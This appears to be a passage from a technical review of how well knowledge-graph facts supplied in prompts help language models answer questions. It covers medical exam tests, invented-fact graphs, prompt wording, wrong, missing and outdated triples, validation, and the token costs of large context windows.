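The first experiment used 150 questions from MedQA, the licensing exam set, and facts from the public graph PrimeKG. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No retrieval | Pasted triples | Agent-written queries |
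|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 92.0 |

The largest change is 3.4 points, or five questions out of 150. In an earlier pilot with eight questions, the effect fell from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 12.5 as the models got stronger, but these figures represent only two more correct answers and one fewer. The pattern did not appear in the larger test. That test has margins of error of 4 to 7 points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

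Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's explanation is that the models had already learned PrimeKG's facts, which are public. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-4.1 nano got 29% of the questions wrong. The graph may have lacked the facts needed to answer those questions, the queries may have returned other facts, or the model may have had trouble reasoning about the case. Most queries returned something, but the study doesn't report how often the results included the fact needed to answer the question.

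In other medical systems, the deciding fact often could not reach the model. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies that used the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large American collection of medical vocabularies, and found mostly modest gains. One system, QA-GNN, looks for paths from concepts in the question to concepts in the answer options, but it matched no concept in 58.8% of MedQA's answer options. A different matching tool missed only about 1% of them, but when the researchers checked a sample of its matches by hand, only 36% were correct. They conclude that nobody has yet tested UMLS in a way that would reveal its contribution. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used a different graph and a different way of matching names, so the criticism may not apply to them, but their null result leaves the same question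 open.

Other evidence suggests that medical graphs can help on the same exam. *MedKGent* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MedQA rose from 59.9% to 68.3% when it was given facts from a graph built by language-model agents. An older graph, SemMedDB, gave smaller gains. All five models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, improved with either graph under the same retriever settings and prompts. These models are older than GPT-5.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo started below every model in the table above. The null result is therefore best limited to the one graph, two search methods and four models that produced it.

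### Facts that no model could have learned

For their second experiment, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru invented a medical graph of fictional drugs, diseases and symptoms. Without access to the graph, the same four models got 21% to 23% of 150 multiple-choice questions right, about what guessing among four options would give. With agent-written queries, GPT-4.1 nano reached 98.7% and the other three reached 100%. The gain was similar when the researchers regenerated the graph from other random starting points.

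This experiment differs from the first in how well the questions fit the graph, as well as in the novelty of the facts. The researchers wrote the invented questions so that the graph could answer them, and every query succeeded. MedQA's questions describe whole patients and weren't written for PrimeKG.

A third experiment removed much of this difference by putting both kinds of fact in one graph. It had 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease, and 80 invented ones:

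| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts, no retrieval | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Known facts, with graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Invented facts, no retrieval | 22.5 | 25.0 | 32.5 | 31.2 |
| Invented facts, with graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For the known facts, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru chose ones that the models reliably knew. The models already answered every question correctly without the graph, so adding it could not improve their scores. A more informative test would use facts that a model gets right about half the time, and Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they have not run one.

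The average gain also depends on the mix of questions. Across all 104 facts, GPT-5.2 gained about 53 points. With 80 known facts and 24 invented ones, it would have gained about 16. An overall gain is therefore of little use to a hospital that doesn't know what share of its questions depend on facts the model has never seen.

The lookup without a model also scored 100% on both kinds of fact. Each question asked for one link in the graph, so a database query was enough.

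### Harder questions about invented names

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, tested novelty with questions that need several facts. They had a language model write documents from connected facts in Wikidata, then made a second copy of the collection with invented names for the people, places and organisations. Each copy had the same 1,200 questions. With no documents, the six models tested, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, scored an F1 of about 0.20 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones.

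When the researchers supplied all the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, the models did at least as well with invented names as with real ones. When the system had to search for the documents in a single step, it found fewer of the right ones for invented names, and real names kept their advantage. For GPT-5 mini, the advantage grew by 0.04. Novel facts, which a model most needs to be given, may therefore also be the hardest for a retriever to find. This problem didn't arise with Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's invented graph, where every query succeeded.

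Models may also reason slightly less well about unfamiliar information. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and on versions with invented names, numbers and dates. The accuracy of the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. All nine models lost accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers had changed with the text. Only 1% to 3% of their wrong answers on these questions matched the real-world answer, so they were not simply repeating what they remembered. Scores of 100% on one-step questions probably overstate how well a model would handle harder questions about a private graph.

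### The same facts as ordinary text

Neither of those studies used a graph at the moment of answering. To find out whether the graph itself matters, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru put 40 novel facts into written passages and asked two questions about each:

| Arm | Correct answers | Calls to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 20% | 80 |
| Source text | 100% | 80 |
| Text to graph | 100% | 40 |

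The passage improved accuracy as much as the graph did, so the gain came from supplying facts the models lacked rather than from how those facts were structured. Of the study's results, this one matters most for choosing between a graph and free text, though it covers only simple facts. The researchers also gave the model the right passage, so the experiment doesn't compare searching a graph with searching a collection of documents.

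The graph halved the number of calls because the model read each passage once and a lookup answered the second question. This reduction depends on repeated questions about the same fact. If each fact had come up only once, both arms would have needed 40 calls.

All these experiments use the researchers' own database product. *Samyama* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes it and lists the features of a licensed enterprise edition. Because the researchers have an interest in results that favour graphs, the null result on MedQA and the tie with plain text are more convincing. The perfect scores on a graph they invented deserve independent replication, and they have released the code for it.

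### Known, inferable and novel facts

Models can correctly answer questions about new facts without being given those facts. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. They asked which drug treats a given condition and used other recent drugs as the wrong options. Without any supplied facts, the models answered correctly about 84% of the time.

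Many of the names gave the answer away. Official drug names share endings that mark a drug's type. A name ending in "-penem" belongs to a family of antibiotics, which suggests an infection, and "-trelvir" marks a group of antivirals that includes treatments for COVID-19. The study therefore supports sorting facts into three kinds:

- A known fact is one the model can recall from training.
- An inferable fact is one the model has not met but can work out, for example from a name.
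- A novel fact is one it can neither recall nor work out.

In the warfarin case, the bleeding risk from NSAIDs is known. The type of a new painkiller would be inferable if its name ended in "-profen", as ibuprofen's does. Patient 17's warfarin use is novel to any model that has not seen the patient's record, so it is the only one of these facts that the prompt must include.

Among the 13 drugs, the clearest case of a novel fact was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. Without the graph, the models chose it correctly once in 12 attempts, while both the lookup and the agent-written queries found it. The models linked tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, about 83% of the time, although the name offers no obvious clue. Memory is at least as likely an explanation as inference, which is how Mandarapu and Kunkunuru classify the result, because companies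 often publish trial results years before a drug's approval. An approval date after the end of training therefore doesn't make a fact novel, and a safer check is to ask the model several times without supplying the fact, with the options in different orders.

### When the prompt forbids using memory

Canedo's 125 questions are about public facts from Wikidata, which the models had probably met in training. On Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's account, supplying the facts should have helped only a little. Instead, it produced some of the largest gains in this literature. The scores below are F1:

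| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 46 | 36 | 29 | 12 |
| No facts, strict prompt | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| Graph facts, strict prompt | 0.823 | 0.567 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| Gain from the facts | 0.809 | 0.521 | 0.268 | 0.147 |
| No facts, free to use memory | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Canedo states the last row's four-hop score directly, and the other three follow from the differences the paper reports.

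The gains are large because both arms used the strict prompt, which tells the model to use only the provided facts. In the arm without facts, the prompt said that none were available, so the models mostly gave no answer, even when they could have answered correctly from memory. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's models were allowed to answer from memory, so their baseline was much higher.

The gain at four hops is inconclusive. It averages 0.147 across 12 questions, but seven of them showed no benefit, and the average falls to 0.028 without the two largest gains. If the facts made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 11% of the time. As with the notation results, the decline from one hop to four may be partly due to the switch to a different set of questions.

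Changing the prompt had a very large effect even when neither arm included facts. Across all the questions, F1 was 0.299 when the models could use their memory and 0.035 under the strict prompt. A reworded grounding instruction gave 0.019, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular phrase. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the grounding instruction, because the strict prompt also required a fixed answer format, while the prompt behind the 0.299 only asked models to answer to the best of their knowledge. However, format alone seems unlikely to explain a drop of nearly 90%.

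If the prompt limits the model to the supplied facts and there are none, declining to answer is correct, but it scores zero on F1. A low score here is therefore not a failure by the model. Developers may want a model used in a hospital to decline in such cases.

### A finding that came from the baseline

Canedo's first analysis compared an arm that had the graph facts and the strict prompt with an arm that had no facts and a prompt that allowed the use of memory. The facts seemed to help at one and two hops but to lower F1 by 0.082 at three hops and 0.338 at four. Canedo took this as evidence that facts written into a prompt interfere with multi-hop reasoning.

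In the table, models using their memory scored about 0.55 at four hops, while models given the facts and a strict prompt that barred them from using their memory scored 0.208. The difference therefore combined the effect of the facts with the effect of the prompt. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both arms, the apparent harm from the facts disappeared, and the paper retracts the finding.

Researchers can easily make the mistake of deleting the instruction to use the supplied facts along with the facts themselves, because the instruction looks pointless without them. Canedo suspects that other studies have made the same mistake but has not checked.

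Despite the retraction, graph facts may still hurt in some cases. When models had the facts and could also use their memory, they beat the memory-only baseline by 0.699 at one hop and 0.234 at two. At three hops there was no clear difference, and at four hops they scored 0.120 lower. The wording of the two prompts still differed, however, and few of the four-hop questions came with complete answers. One question was where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, but the system misidentified Pope and supplied facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. To test whether the facts themselves lower scores, a researcher would need to run the same permissive prompt with and without them.

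### A cost that the scoring could not measure

Developers mostly need to know what harm the grounding instruction does when the right facts are in the prompt. The instruction could stop a model from inventing an interaction between two drugs, but it could also stop the model from mentioning a real danger that is missing from the graph. Canedo compared prompts with and without the instruction when the right facts were included, and the result depended on the scoring program.

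The program first looks for a line beginning with "Answer:", which the strict prompt requires. If it finds none, a fallback searches the free text for the answer. The permissive prompt sets no format, so all 76 answers recovered by the fallback came from that prompt. On the same set of answers, the strict prompt appeared to lower F1 by 0.045 with the fallback on and to raise it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both differences were statistically significant.

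The error is in the measurement, so adding more questions would not help. Fixing it would require both prompts to ask for the same format, and a check that the program reads answers from each equally well. The strict prompt also makes the model list its evidence, which can affect the score by itself. When Canedo had the models give their evidence before the answer, F1 fell by 0.021. The restriction and the evidence list would need separate tests.

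### A pizza ontology and a Wikidata agent

Scoring is also the main weakness of a small experiment that put an entire ontology into the prompt. *Beyond Statistical Parroting* (Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues, 2025) used the Pizza Ontology, a teaching example with 100 classes and 800 axioms (formal statements). The researchers wrote 60 questions, dropped nine as flawed, and tested three Qwen2.5 models and three Llama 3 models on the other 51.

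A program turned each answer and its reference answer into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and scored how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction. The percentages are therefore not shares of correct answers. With the ontology in RDF/XML, the score rose from 45.7% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 46.4% to 55.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, but fell from 39.7% to 34.7% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On the six questions that combined several conditions, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 46.2% to 36.0%.

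These percentages measure similarity to a reference answer, not accuracy. "Yes, it is a cheese pizza" and "No, it is not a cheese pizza" could score as similar because they are about the same thing, although one of them is wrong. A model that copies the ontology's vocabulary can also move closer to the reference answer without being more correct. The measure therefore can't establish the paper's conclusion that ontologies significantly reduce hallucination.

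The subject is familiar, but some of the facts may have been new to the models. The reference answer to one question lists Napoletana, Veneziana and "Real Italian Pizza" as the pizzas with a thin and crispy base. This follows the ontology's own classification, and a model trained on a lot of text about pizza could reasonably answer differently. No arm gave the models the same information in ordinary sentences, so the experiment did not test whether the formal structure helped. Among the four ontology notations, RDF/XML scored highest for five of the six models, although it came last in Canedo's test. The Pizza Ontology gives its relations readable names such as `hasTopping`, which is consistent with the idea that missing names, not the syntax, caused the low scores in Canedo's test.

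Some experiments give the model other sources besides a graph. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Alsayyed, Khelfa and Hawash put 80 questions to Qwen2.5-32B. One automatic evaluator rated 77.5% of the answers factual when the model could look things up in Wikidata, against 38.75% when it had only the question. A second evaluator gave 60% and 32.5%. However, the model could also read Wikipedia articles when Wikidata gave too little, and the reference answers came mainly from Wikipedia. The improvement may be real, but the experiment doesn't show that the graph caused it.

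### A checklist for a fair comparison

Anyone who tests a model with and without graph facts, or reads such a test, can check the following:

- Ask every question without the facts first, and report the gain separately for facts the model already knew.
- Use the same prompt in both arms, changing only the facts. Run the pair once with the grounding instruction and once with permission to use memory.
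- Include an arm with the same facts in ordinary sentences. Without it, a gain says nothing about structure.
- Include a lookup without a model, to see whether the questions need one.
- Report how often the deciding facts reached the prompt. If they seldom did, the test is about retrieval.
- Require the same answer format in every arm, and check by hand that the scoring program reads each arm's answers correctly.
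- Include questions that the supplied facts can't answer, and score a refusal as correct when the prompt calls for one.
- Make sure the system can't read the source of the reference answers unless that source is what the experiment is testing.
- Use enough questions. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 150 questions give a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and 1,000 give about 2.5.

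## Wrong, irrelevant and missing facts

Most of the experiments so far gave the model correct facts. Real graphs have gaps and mistakes, and a retriever may select facts that have nothing to do with the question. In the warfarin case, the facts in the prompt could be at fault in four ways:

- Some triples are irrelevant, such as facts about another patient's diabetes.
- Part of the answer path is missing, such as the triple that identifies ibuprofen as an NSAID.
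- A triple is false or out of date. For example, the graph may still list warfarin for Patient 17, who stopped taking it last month.
- The triples are all correct but in an unhelpful order.

### Irrelevant and reordered triples

Canedo tested the effect of irrelevant triples without changing the number of triples in the prompt. Every prompt had 50 triples, including the whole answer path. Canedo then replaced some or all of the other triples with ones from an unrelated question. Context precision is the share of the 50 triples that came from the question's own subgraph:

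| Context precision | Distractors replaced | F1 | Evidence faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | None | 0.579 | 0.914 |
| 0.86 | A quarter | 0.584 | 0.902 |
| 0.73 | Half | 0.583 | 0.893 |
| 0.51 | All | 0.583 | 0.888 |

F1 changed by +0.003 between the first row and the last, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The models' memory doesn't seem to explain this result, because the change was still only +0.015 on the 48 questions they could not answer without facts, although the interval was wider.

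Evidence faithfulness fell slightly, which Canedo attributes to models citing irrelevant triples more often. However, this measure counts any triple in the prompt as faithful, relevant or not, so the fall means the models cited more triples that were not in the prompt. Canedo's explanation would hold only if the program had checked citations against the original subgraph.

Even at a context precision of 1.00, the prompt contained distractors, because on average 27 of its 50 triples were off the answer path. The experiment therefore compares distractors about nearby entities with distractors about unrelated entities, which may be easier to ignore. It covers only four of Canedo's six models, and only prose.

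Related but irrelevant facts can mislead a model even when the retrieved facts include the answer. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked for the actor Ian Holm's spouse. It retrieved the triple naming Penelope Wilton, along with many facts about other actors' types of union, and answered "Marriage". The systems in that study used Llama 2 7B or GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

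The order of the triples also had no measurable effect in Canedo's main test or in a repeat with 200 triples, where putting the answer path first changed F1 by −0.005. But 200 triples written as prose come to only about 2,600 tokens, so order could still matter in much longer prompts.

### Facts from the wrong question

In another experiment, Canedo replaced the whole subgraph, including the answer path, with one from a different question. The F1 scores, this time for all six models, were:

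| | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |

Under the strict prompt, a model should decline to answer when the facts it is given are about something else. Canedo says that the score of 0.005 reflects models declining, but also concludes that models do not signal when their context is wrong. These two statements are hard to reconcile. A prescriber would care a great deal whether a model declined or gave a wrong answer, but F1 can't show which happened because both score zero.

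Under the permissive prompt, the models could fall back on memory. Their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on questions they could not. The average of 0.231 therefore does not indicate how a system would perform on a hospital's private records, which are not in the model's memory.

This experiment removes the correct facts and adds unrelated ones at the same time, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also doesn't measure deliberate poisoning, because the added facts were not chosen to contradict the right answer. The equivalent for the warfarin question would be adding facts about a football club, whereas an attacker would more likely add a false claim about warfarin. Other research has found that deliberately corrupting a graph can greatly reduce a system's accuracy, so developers need to control who can edit it.

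Canedo also tried to estimate how much irrelevant facts keep a model from using its own knowledge. F1 was 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with another question's facts and the permissive prompt, a difference of 0.068. But the two scores came from different prompts, the same flaw that led Canedo to retract the earlier finding about multi-hop questions, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

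The direction of the effect also varied by model. GPT-5's score rose from 0.334 with no facts to 0.387 with the wrong facts, and GPT-5 Mini's rose from 0.282 to 0.356. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell almost to zero.

### Missing facts

Canedo compared a complete answer path with none at all, but real graphs are more likely to lack part of the path. *Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025), which presents a system that splits a graph among several agents, covers some of the cases in between. It reports that accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the paths that supported the answers.

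It also matters which facts are missing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, removed up to 30% of the triples from the subgraphs of 1,050 questions. They chose the triples in four ways: at random, next to the entity in the question, by removing the most common relations first, or within a hop of the answer. Four small open models read the remaining triples as text. The last four columns show how much F1 fell:

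| Model | F1 with all facts | Random | Near the question | Common relations | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.213 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.900 | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.055 | 0.170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.844 | 0.061 | −0.005 | 0.040 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.812 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.133 |

Removing facts near the answer harmed every model most. The average loss was 0.302 on questions with several answers and 0.144 on questions with one. It was much larger in small subgraphs (0.267) than in large ones (0.074), perhaps because a large subgraph often has another route to the answer. The small losses from removing facts near the question are harder to interpret, because that condition excluded any triple that included the answer, which sometimes left fewer triples to remove.

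If the only triple that names the answer is missing, reasoning over the remaining facts cannot recover it. Wang and colleagues do not separate questions that became unanswerable from those that only became harder. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier deletion experiments, including their own *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness* (2025), for not making this distinction.

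Their newer benchmark deletes only facts that a model could infer from others. For example, it might delete the triple that names Justin Bieber's brother but keep the ones that link both brothers to their father. In the main tests, random numbers replaced the names of people and things, so models could not answer from memory. All six systems found the deleted answers less often than they had with the complete graph. The drop was smaller for the systems that the researchers had trained on the incomplete graphs.

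The researchers also tested a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph, which fills gaps in the graph from the model's own knowledge. They ran it on a graph of family relationships. Among questions for which it gave at least one correct answer, it included the target answer 96% of the time when the graph contained the triple for that answer, and 28% of the time when the triple was missing. The graph identified people by numbers instead of names, so the model had no useful knowledge of them to draw on.

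About 70% of the errors across the benchmark were failures to retrieve the remaining path. When the researchers supplied that path and the rule for using it, GPT-3.5 Turbo found 84% to 88% of the answers and GPT-4o found 90% to 94%. This suggests that the main difficulty with an incomplete graph is search, at least when another path exists.

However, some of the benchmark's inferences are unsafe. Under one rule, if one man is a child's father and another is the child's uncle, the two men are brothers. But the uncle could be the mother's brother. The researchers kept rules whose conclusions the graph confirmed in as few as 30% of cases, so a system that did not draw some of these conclusions may have been right. A medical system would need to label facts inferred by such rules to distinguish them from recorded ones.

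Some systems try to fill gaps in the graph. *Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) describes one that learns patterns from the rest of the graph, uses them to propose missing links, and has a language model choose among the candidates. The system beat comparable methods on incomplete graphs with several language models, and El Khatib and Difallah conclude that stronger models alone do not make up for missing facts.

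Stronger models can recall more of the public facts in these tests. Without a graph, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 54.1% of one set of multi-hop questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 74.0%. Recalling public facts would not help with a private graph.

Even a correct repair may be impossible to check. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) therefore scores added triples on whether they match the deleted ones and whether a source passage supports them. A prediction that a patient has no allergies could be correct by luck, but a doctor would still want to know that nobody had recorded it.

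### Facts that contradict what the model knows

A false triple can be more dangerous than a missing one, because it can give the model a wrong answer to repeat. In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro (2026) altered the correct answers to 1,462 questions throughout the graph. The changes ranged from slight to significant to absurd, and the most extreme replaced most answers with random characters.

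In the two main methods, a small fine-tuned model first found paths through the graph, and GPT-4.1 nano then answered from them. Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) proposes sequences of relations and looks for matches. Graph-Constrained Reasoning (GCR) can write only paths that exist in the graph, and it also passes on candidate answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the altered graph, the original answer or neither:

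| Change to the answer | GCR: graph | GCR: original | GCR: neither | RoG: graph | RoG: original | RoG: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | – | 13 | 80 | – | 20 |
| Slight | 64 | 10 | 26 | 50 | 21 | 30 |
| Significant | 52 | 11 | 37 | 39 | 20 | 41 |
| Absurd | 63 | 10 | 27 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Random characters | 24 | 21 | 55 | 7 | 35 | 58 |

The model usually followed the false graph more often than it gave the original answer. The conflict also increased the share of answers that matched neither. The same model followed false facts at different rates depending on how it received them, so this rate has to be measured in the full system.

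The larger GPT-4.1 was not clearly safer, although Dell'Oro tested it on only 86 questions. Dell'Oro looked separately at questions that the model had answered correctly on its own and for which the system had found a correct path through the graph. On these questions, slight changes led GPT-4.1 to replace its correct answer with the graph's false one 72% of the time with GCR and 53% with RoG.

For comparison, the thesis cites *ClashEval*, an earlier study that altered text documents, in which GPT-4o did the same 31.3% of the time. This comparison doesn't show that triples are more persuasive than text, because the models and questions differed and Dell'Oro's prompts explicitly told the model to adapt to the supplied information.

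In the thesis, some answers were also marked wrong because of problems with the reference answers. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the model gave without a graph and that were marked wrong. In 44 cases, the reference answer was incomplete, out of date or worded differently. The division between what the model knew and did not know is therefore only approximate.

The way a false fact is presented may affect whether a model accepts it. According to *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), models almost always repeat a false answer when a coherent and persuasive passage supports it. A bare triple contains no supporting argument, so models might resist it more easily. But *Task Matters* (2025) found that models do not always trust the more plausible text when it openly contradicts what they know. In its tests, such conflicts lowered every model's performance on every kind of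 task that needed knowledge, even tasks that needed only the model's own knowledge. A fair comparison of triples and text would need to give the same model the same false fact in both forms.

Sui, He and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, they report that a knowledge graph still reduced hallucination when it was partly wrong. They put errors into parts of DBpedia, a public graph based on Wikipedia, and removed some links. Models then wrote paragraph-long answers to open questions, such as how Aristotle and Alexander the Great were related.

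This does not contradict Dell'Oro's results, because the two studies measured different things. A long answer contains many statements, and a few false triples may affect only some of them. Dell'Oro changed the fact that each question asked for. A decision also often depends on one fact, so Dell'Oro's test is closer to what happens when the graph wrongly lists ibuprofen as safe with warfarin.

### Outdated facts

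An outdated fact was once true, so it can look credible and even have a genuine source. Either the model or the graph may be out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a model naming a former holder of a position as the current one and naming someone who never held it. Ordinary measures of hallucination count these as the same error, but only the first is a sign that the model's knowledge needs updating.

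Following a graph that is more out of date than the model's own knowledge can make the answer worse. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) points out that most tests of question answering over graphs still use Freebase, which has been discontinued. A model may therefore lose points for giving the current answer. Free text can also be out of date, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) is about outdated documents that override answers the model had right.

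A graph can reduce the problem if it stores dates. The triple (Patient 17, takes, warfarin) does not show when it was true. If the graph also records a start and an end date for each prescription, a query can exclude prescriptions that have ended and pass only the rest to the model, but only if someone has entered the end dates.

### Checking the facts before the model sees them

In many systems, nobody notices a bad fact until it produces a bad answer. *TRIAGE* (2026) criticizes several well-known graph retrieval systems for this, which do not check separately whether the facts were extracted correctly, the graph is sound and retrieval worked. Some checks are easier to do on a graph than on free text.

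The first is schema validation, in which software compares each triple with the rules in the ontology. It can reject triples such as (ibuprofen, takes, patient) and flag a prescription without a dose if the rules require one. With free text, a program would first have to work out what each sentence claims. But validation can't detect a false fact that has the correct form. A triple that lists ibuprofen as safe with warfarin would pass, because it links two drugs by a relation that drugs can have.

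Provenance, a record of where each fact came from, can help reviewers catch some of the errors that validation misses. A reviewer who doubts the ibuprofen triple can check whether its source supports it. Each triple can have its own source, whereas a single paragraph in a document may combine claims from several. The source may still be wrong, and many graphs don't record one for every fact.

If a graph stores a fact only once, an editor can also correct it for every later question with one change. If 40 documents repeat the mistake about ibuprofen in different words, someone has to find and change them all. But an error in the graph does more damage, because one wrong edit also affects every later question. And if software regularly rebuilds the graph from the documents, a corrected mistake will return unless someone corrects the documents as well.

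These are good reasons to expect fewer errors, but none of the studies above tests whether such checks reduce wrong decisions. To test this, researchers could plant known errors in a graph and compare a model's decisions with and without the checks. A third arm would give the model the same facts and errors as free text, after reviewers had spent the same amount of time correcting it. The researchers would also need to count the true facts that the checks rejected, since a rule that removes a real drug interaction could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

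## Input length and the context window

A knowledge graph without errors still helps only if its facts reach the model and the model uses them. If the prompt exceeds the context window, some facts never reach the model. Even when the prompt fits, the model may answer less accurately than it would from a shorter one. A developer can check whether the facts fit by counting tokens, but needs an experiment to find out how well the model uses them.

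### How fast a neighbourhood grows

Each prompt in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark contained 200 edges, or triples. The average works out at about 13 tokens per edge for a plain list and 68 for JSON-LD. At those rates, a developer who sets aside 8,000 tokens for facts can fit about 600 edges as a list or 118 as JSON-LD.

Suppose a system doesn't know which facts matter, so it collects everything within a few hops of Patient 17. If each entity it reaches brings b new edges, the number of edges within h hops is

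b + b² + … + bʰ

With 20 new edges per entity, three hops give 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 edges:

| Hops | Edges | Tokens as a list | Tokens as structured JSON | Tokens as JSON-LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 260 | 450 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 420 | 5,600 | 9,500 | 28,400 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 111,000 | 190,000 | 568,000 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 2.2 million | 3.8 million | 11.4 million |

Answering the warfarin question requires only three of the 8,420 edges. A budget of 8,000 tokens would hold 7% of all the edges as a list but only 1.4% as JSON-LD, so the system has to be far more selective about which edges it includes when it uses JSON-LD.

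The calculation assumes that every edge leads to a new entity with 20 further edges. Real neighbourhoods overlap, since many patients take the same few hundred drugs, and this lowers the count. But real graphs also contain hubs with far more than 20 edges, which raise it. PrimeKG, the public medical graph, has about 60 links per entity. If each entity added 60 new edges, two hops would bring in 3,660 edges.

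The token counts are also approximate. They come from facts about countries, and long chemical names would take more tokens. They probably include the question and the instructions, which slightly overstates the number of tokens per edge. JSON-LD can also take fewer than 68 tokens per triple. Canedo's version, which used short prefixes and put each entity's name beside its identifier, took about 33. At that rate the three-hop neighbourhood would need about 277,000 tokens.

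### Windows and prices in December 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, lists the same limits for the model's successor, released on 17 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have windows of one million tokens. The three-hop neighbourhood fits into all of these windows, even as JSON-LD, but the four-hop neighbourhood is too large for any of them, even as a list.

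Some whole graphs now nearly fit in a model's context window. The countries graph used in Markowitz and colleagues' benchmark has 63,313 facts, which would take about 837,000 tokens as a list and 4.3 million as JSON-LD.

However, a newer model may split the same text into more tokens. Anthropic says that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words with its current tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, compared with 750,000 words for its models before Claude Opus 4.7. The same prose therefore takes about 35% more tokens. If that ratio also applies to triples, the countries graph no longer fits, but the three-hop neighbourhood in JSON-LD still does, at about 768,000 tokens.

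Fitting the facts in can be expensive. The last two columns show what it would cost to send the three-hop neighbourhood once, without the charge for the answer:

| Model | Price per million input tokens | List (111,000 tokens) | JSON-LD (568,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10, or $20 for long prompts | $1.11 | $11.36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, or $16 for long prompts | $0.89 | $9.09 |
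| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.89 | $4.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.44 | $2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.22 | $1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | from $0.10 | from $0.01 | from $0.06 |

OpenAI charges its higher price for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens, so a fivefold difference in length becomes a tenfold difference in price. A hospital that used GPT-6.2 Astra to check 10,000 prescriptions in this way would pay about $8,900 with the list and $90,900 with JSON-LD.

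With caching, the provider stores the start of a prompt after processing it once and charges much less when later prompts begin with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so rereading the JSON-LD neighbourhood would cost about 11 cents. But each patient has a different neighbourhood, so to benefit across patients, a developer would have to put the shared facts about drugs first and the patient's own facts after them.

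Using a cheap model also lowers the cost. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, or $0.20 for long prompts. But cheap models may be less accurate. In Canedo's notation experiment, the cheaper models lost the most accuracy when the facts were in JSON-LD.

When developers run a model on their own hardware, longer inputs make it slower and use more memory. *You don't need long context* (2026) shows this with measurements of several open models on a small Nvidia computer. It reports a difference in cost of up to seven times on leading open-weight models.

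### Losing accuracy to length alone

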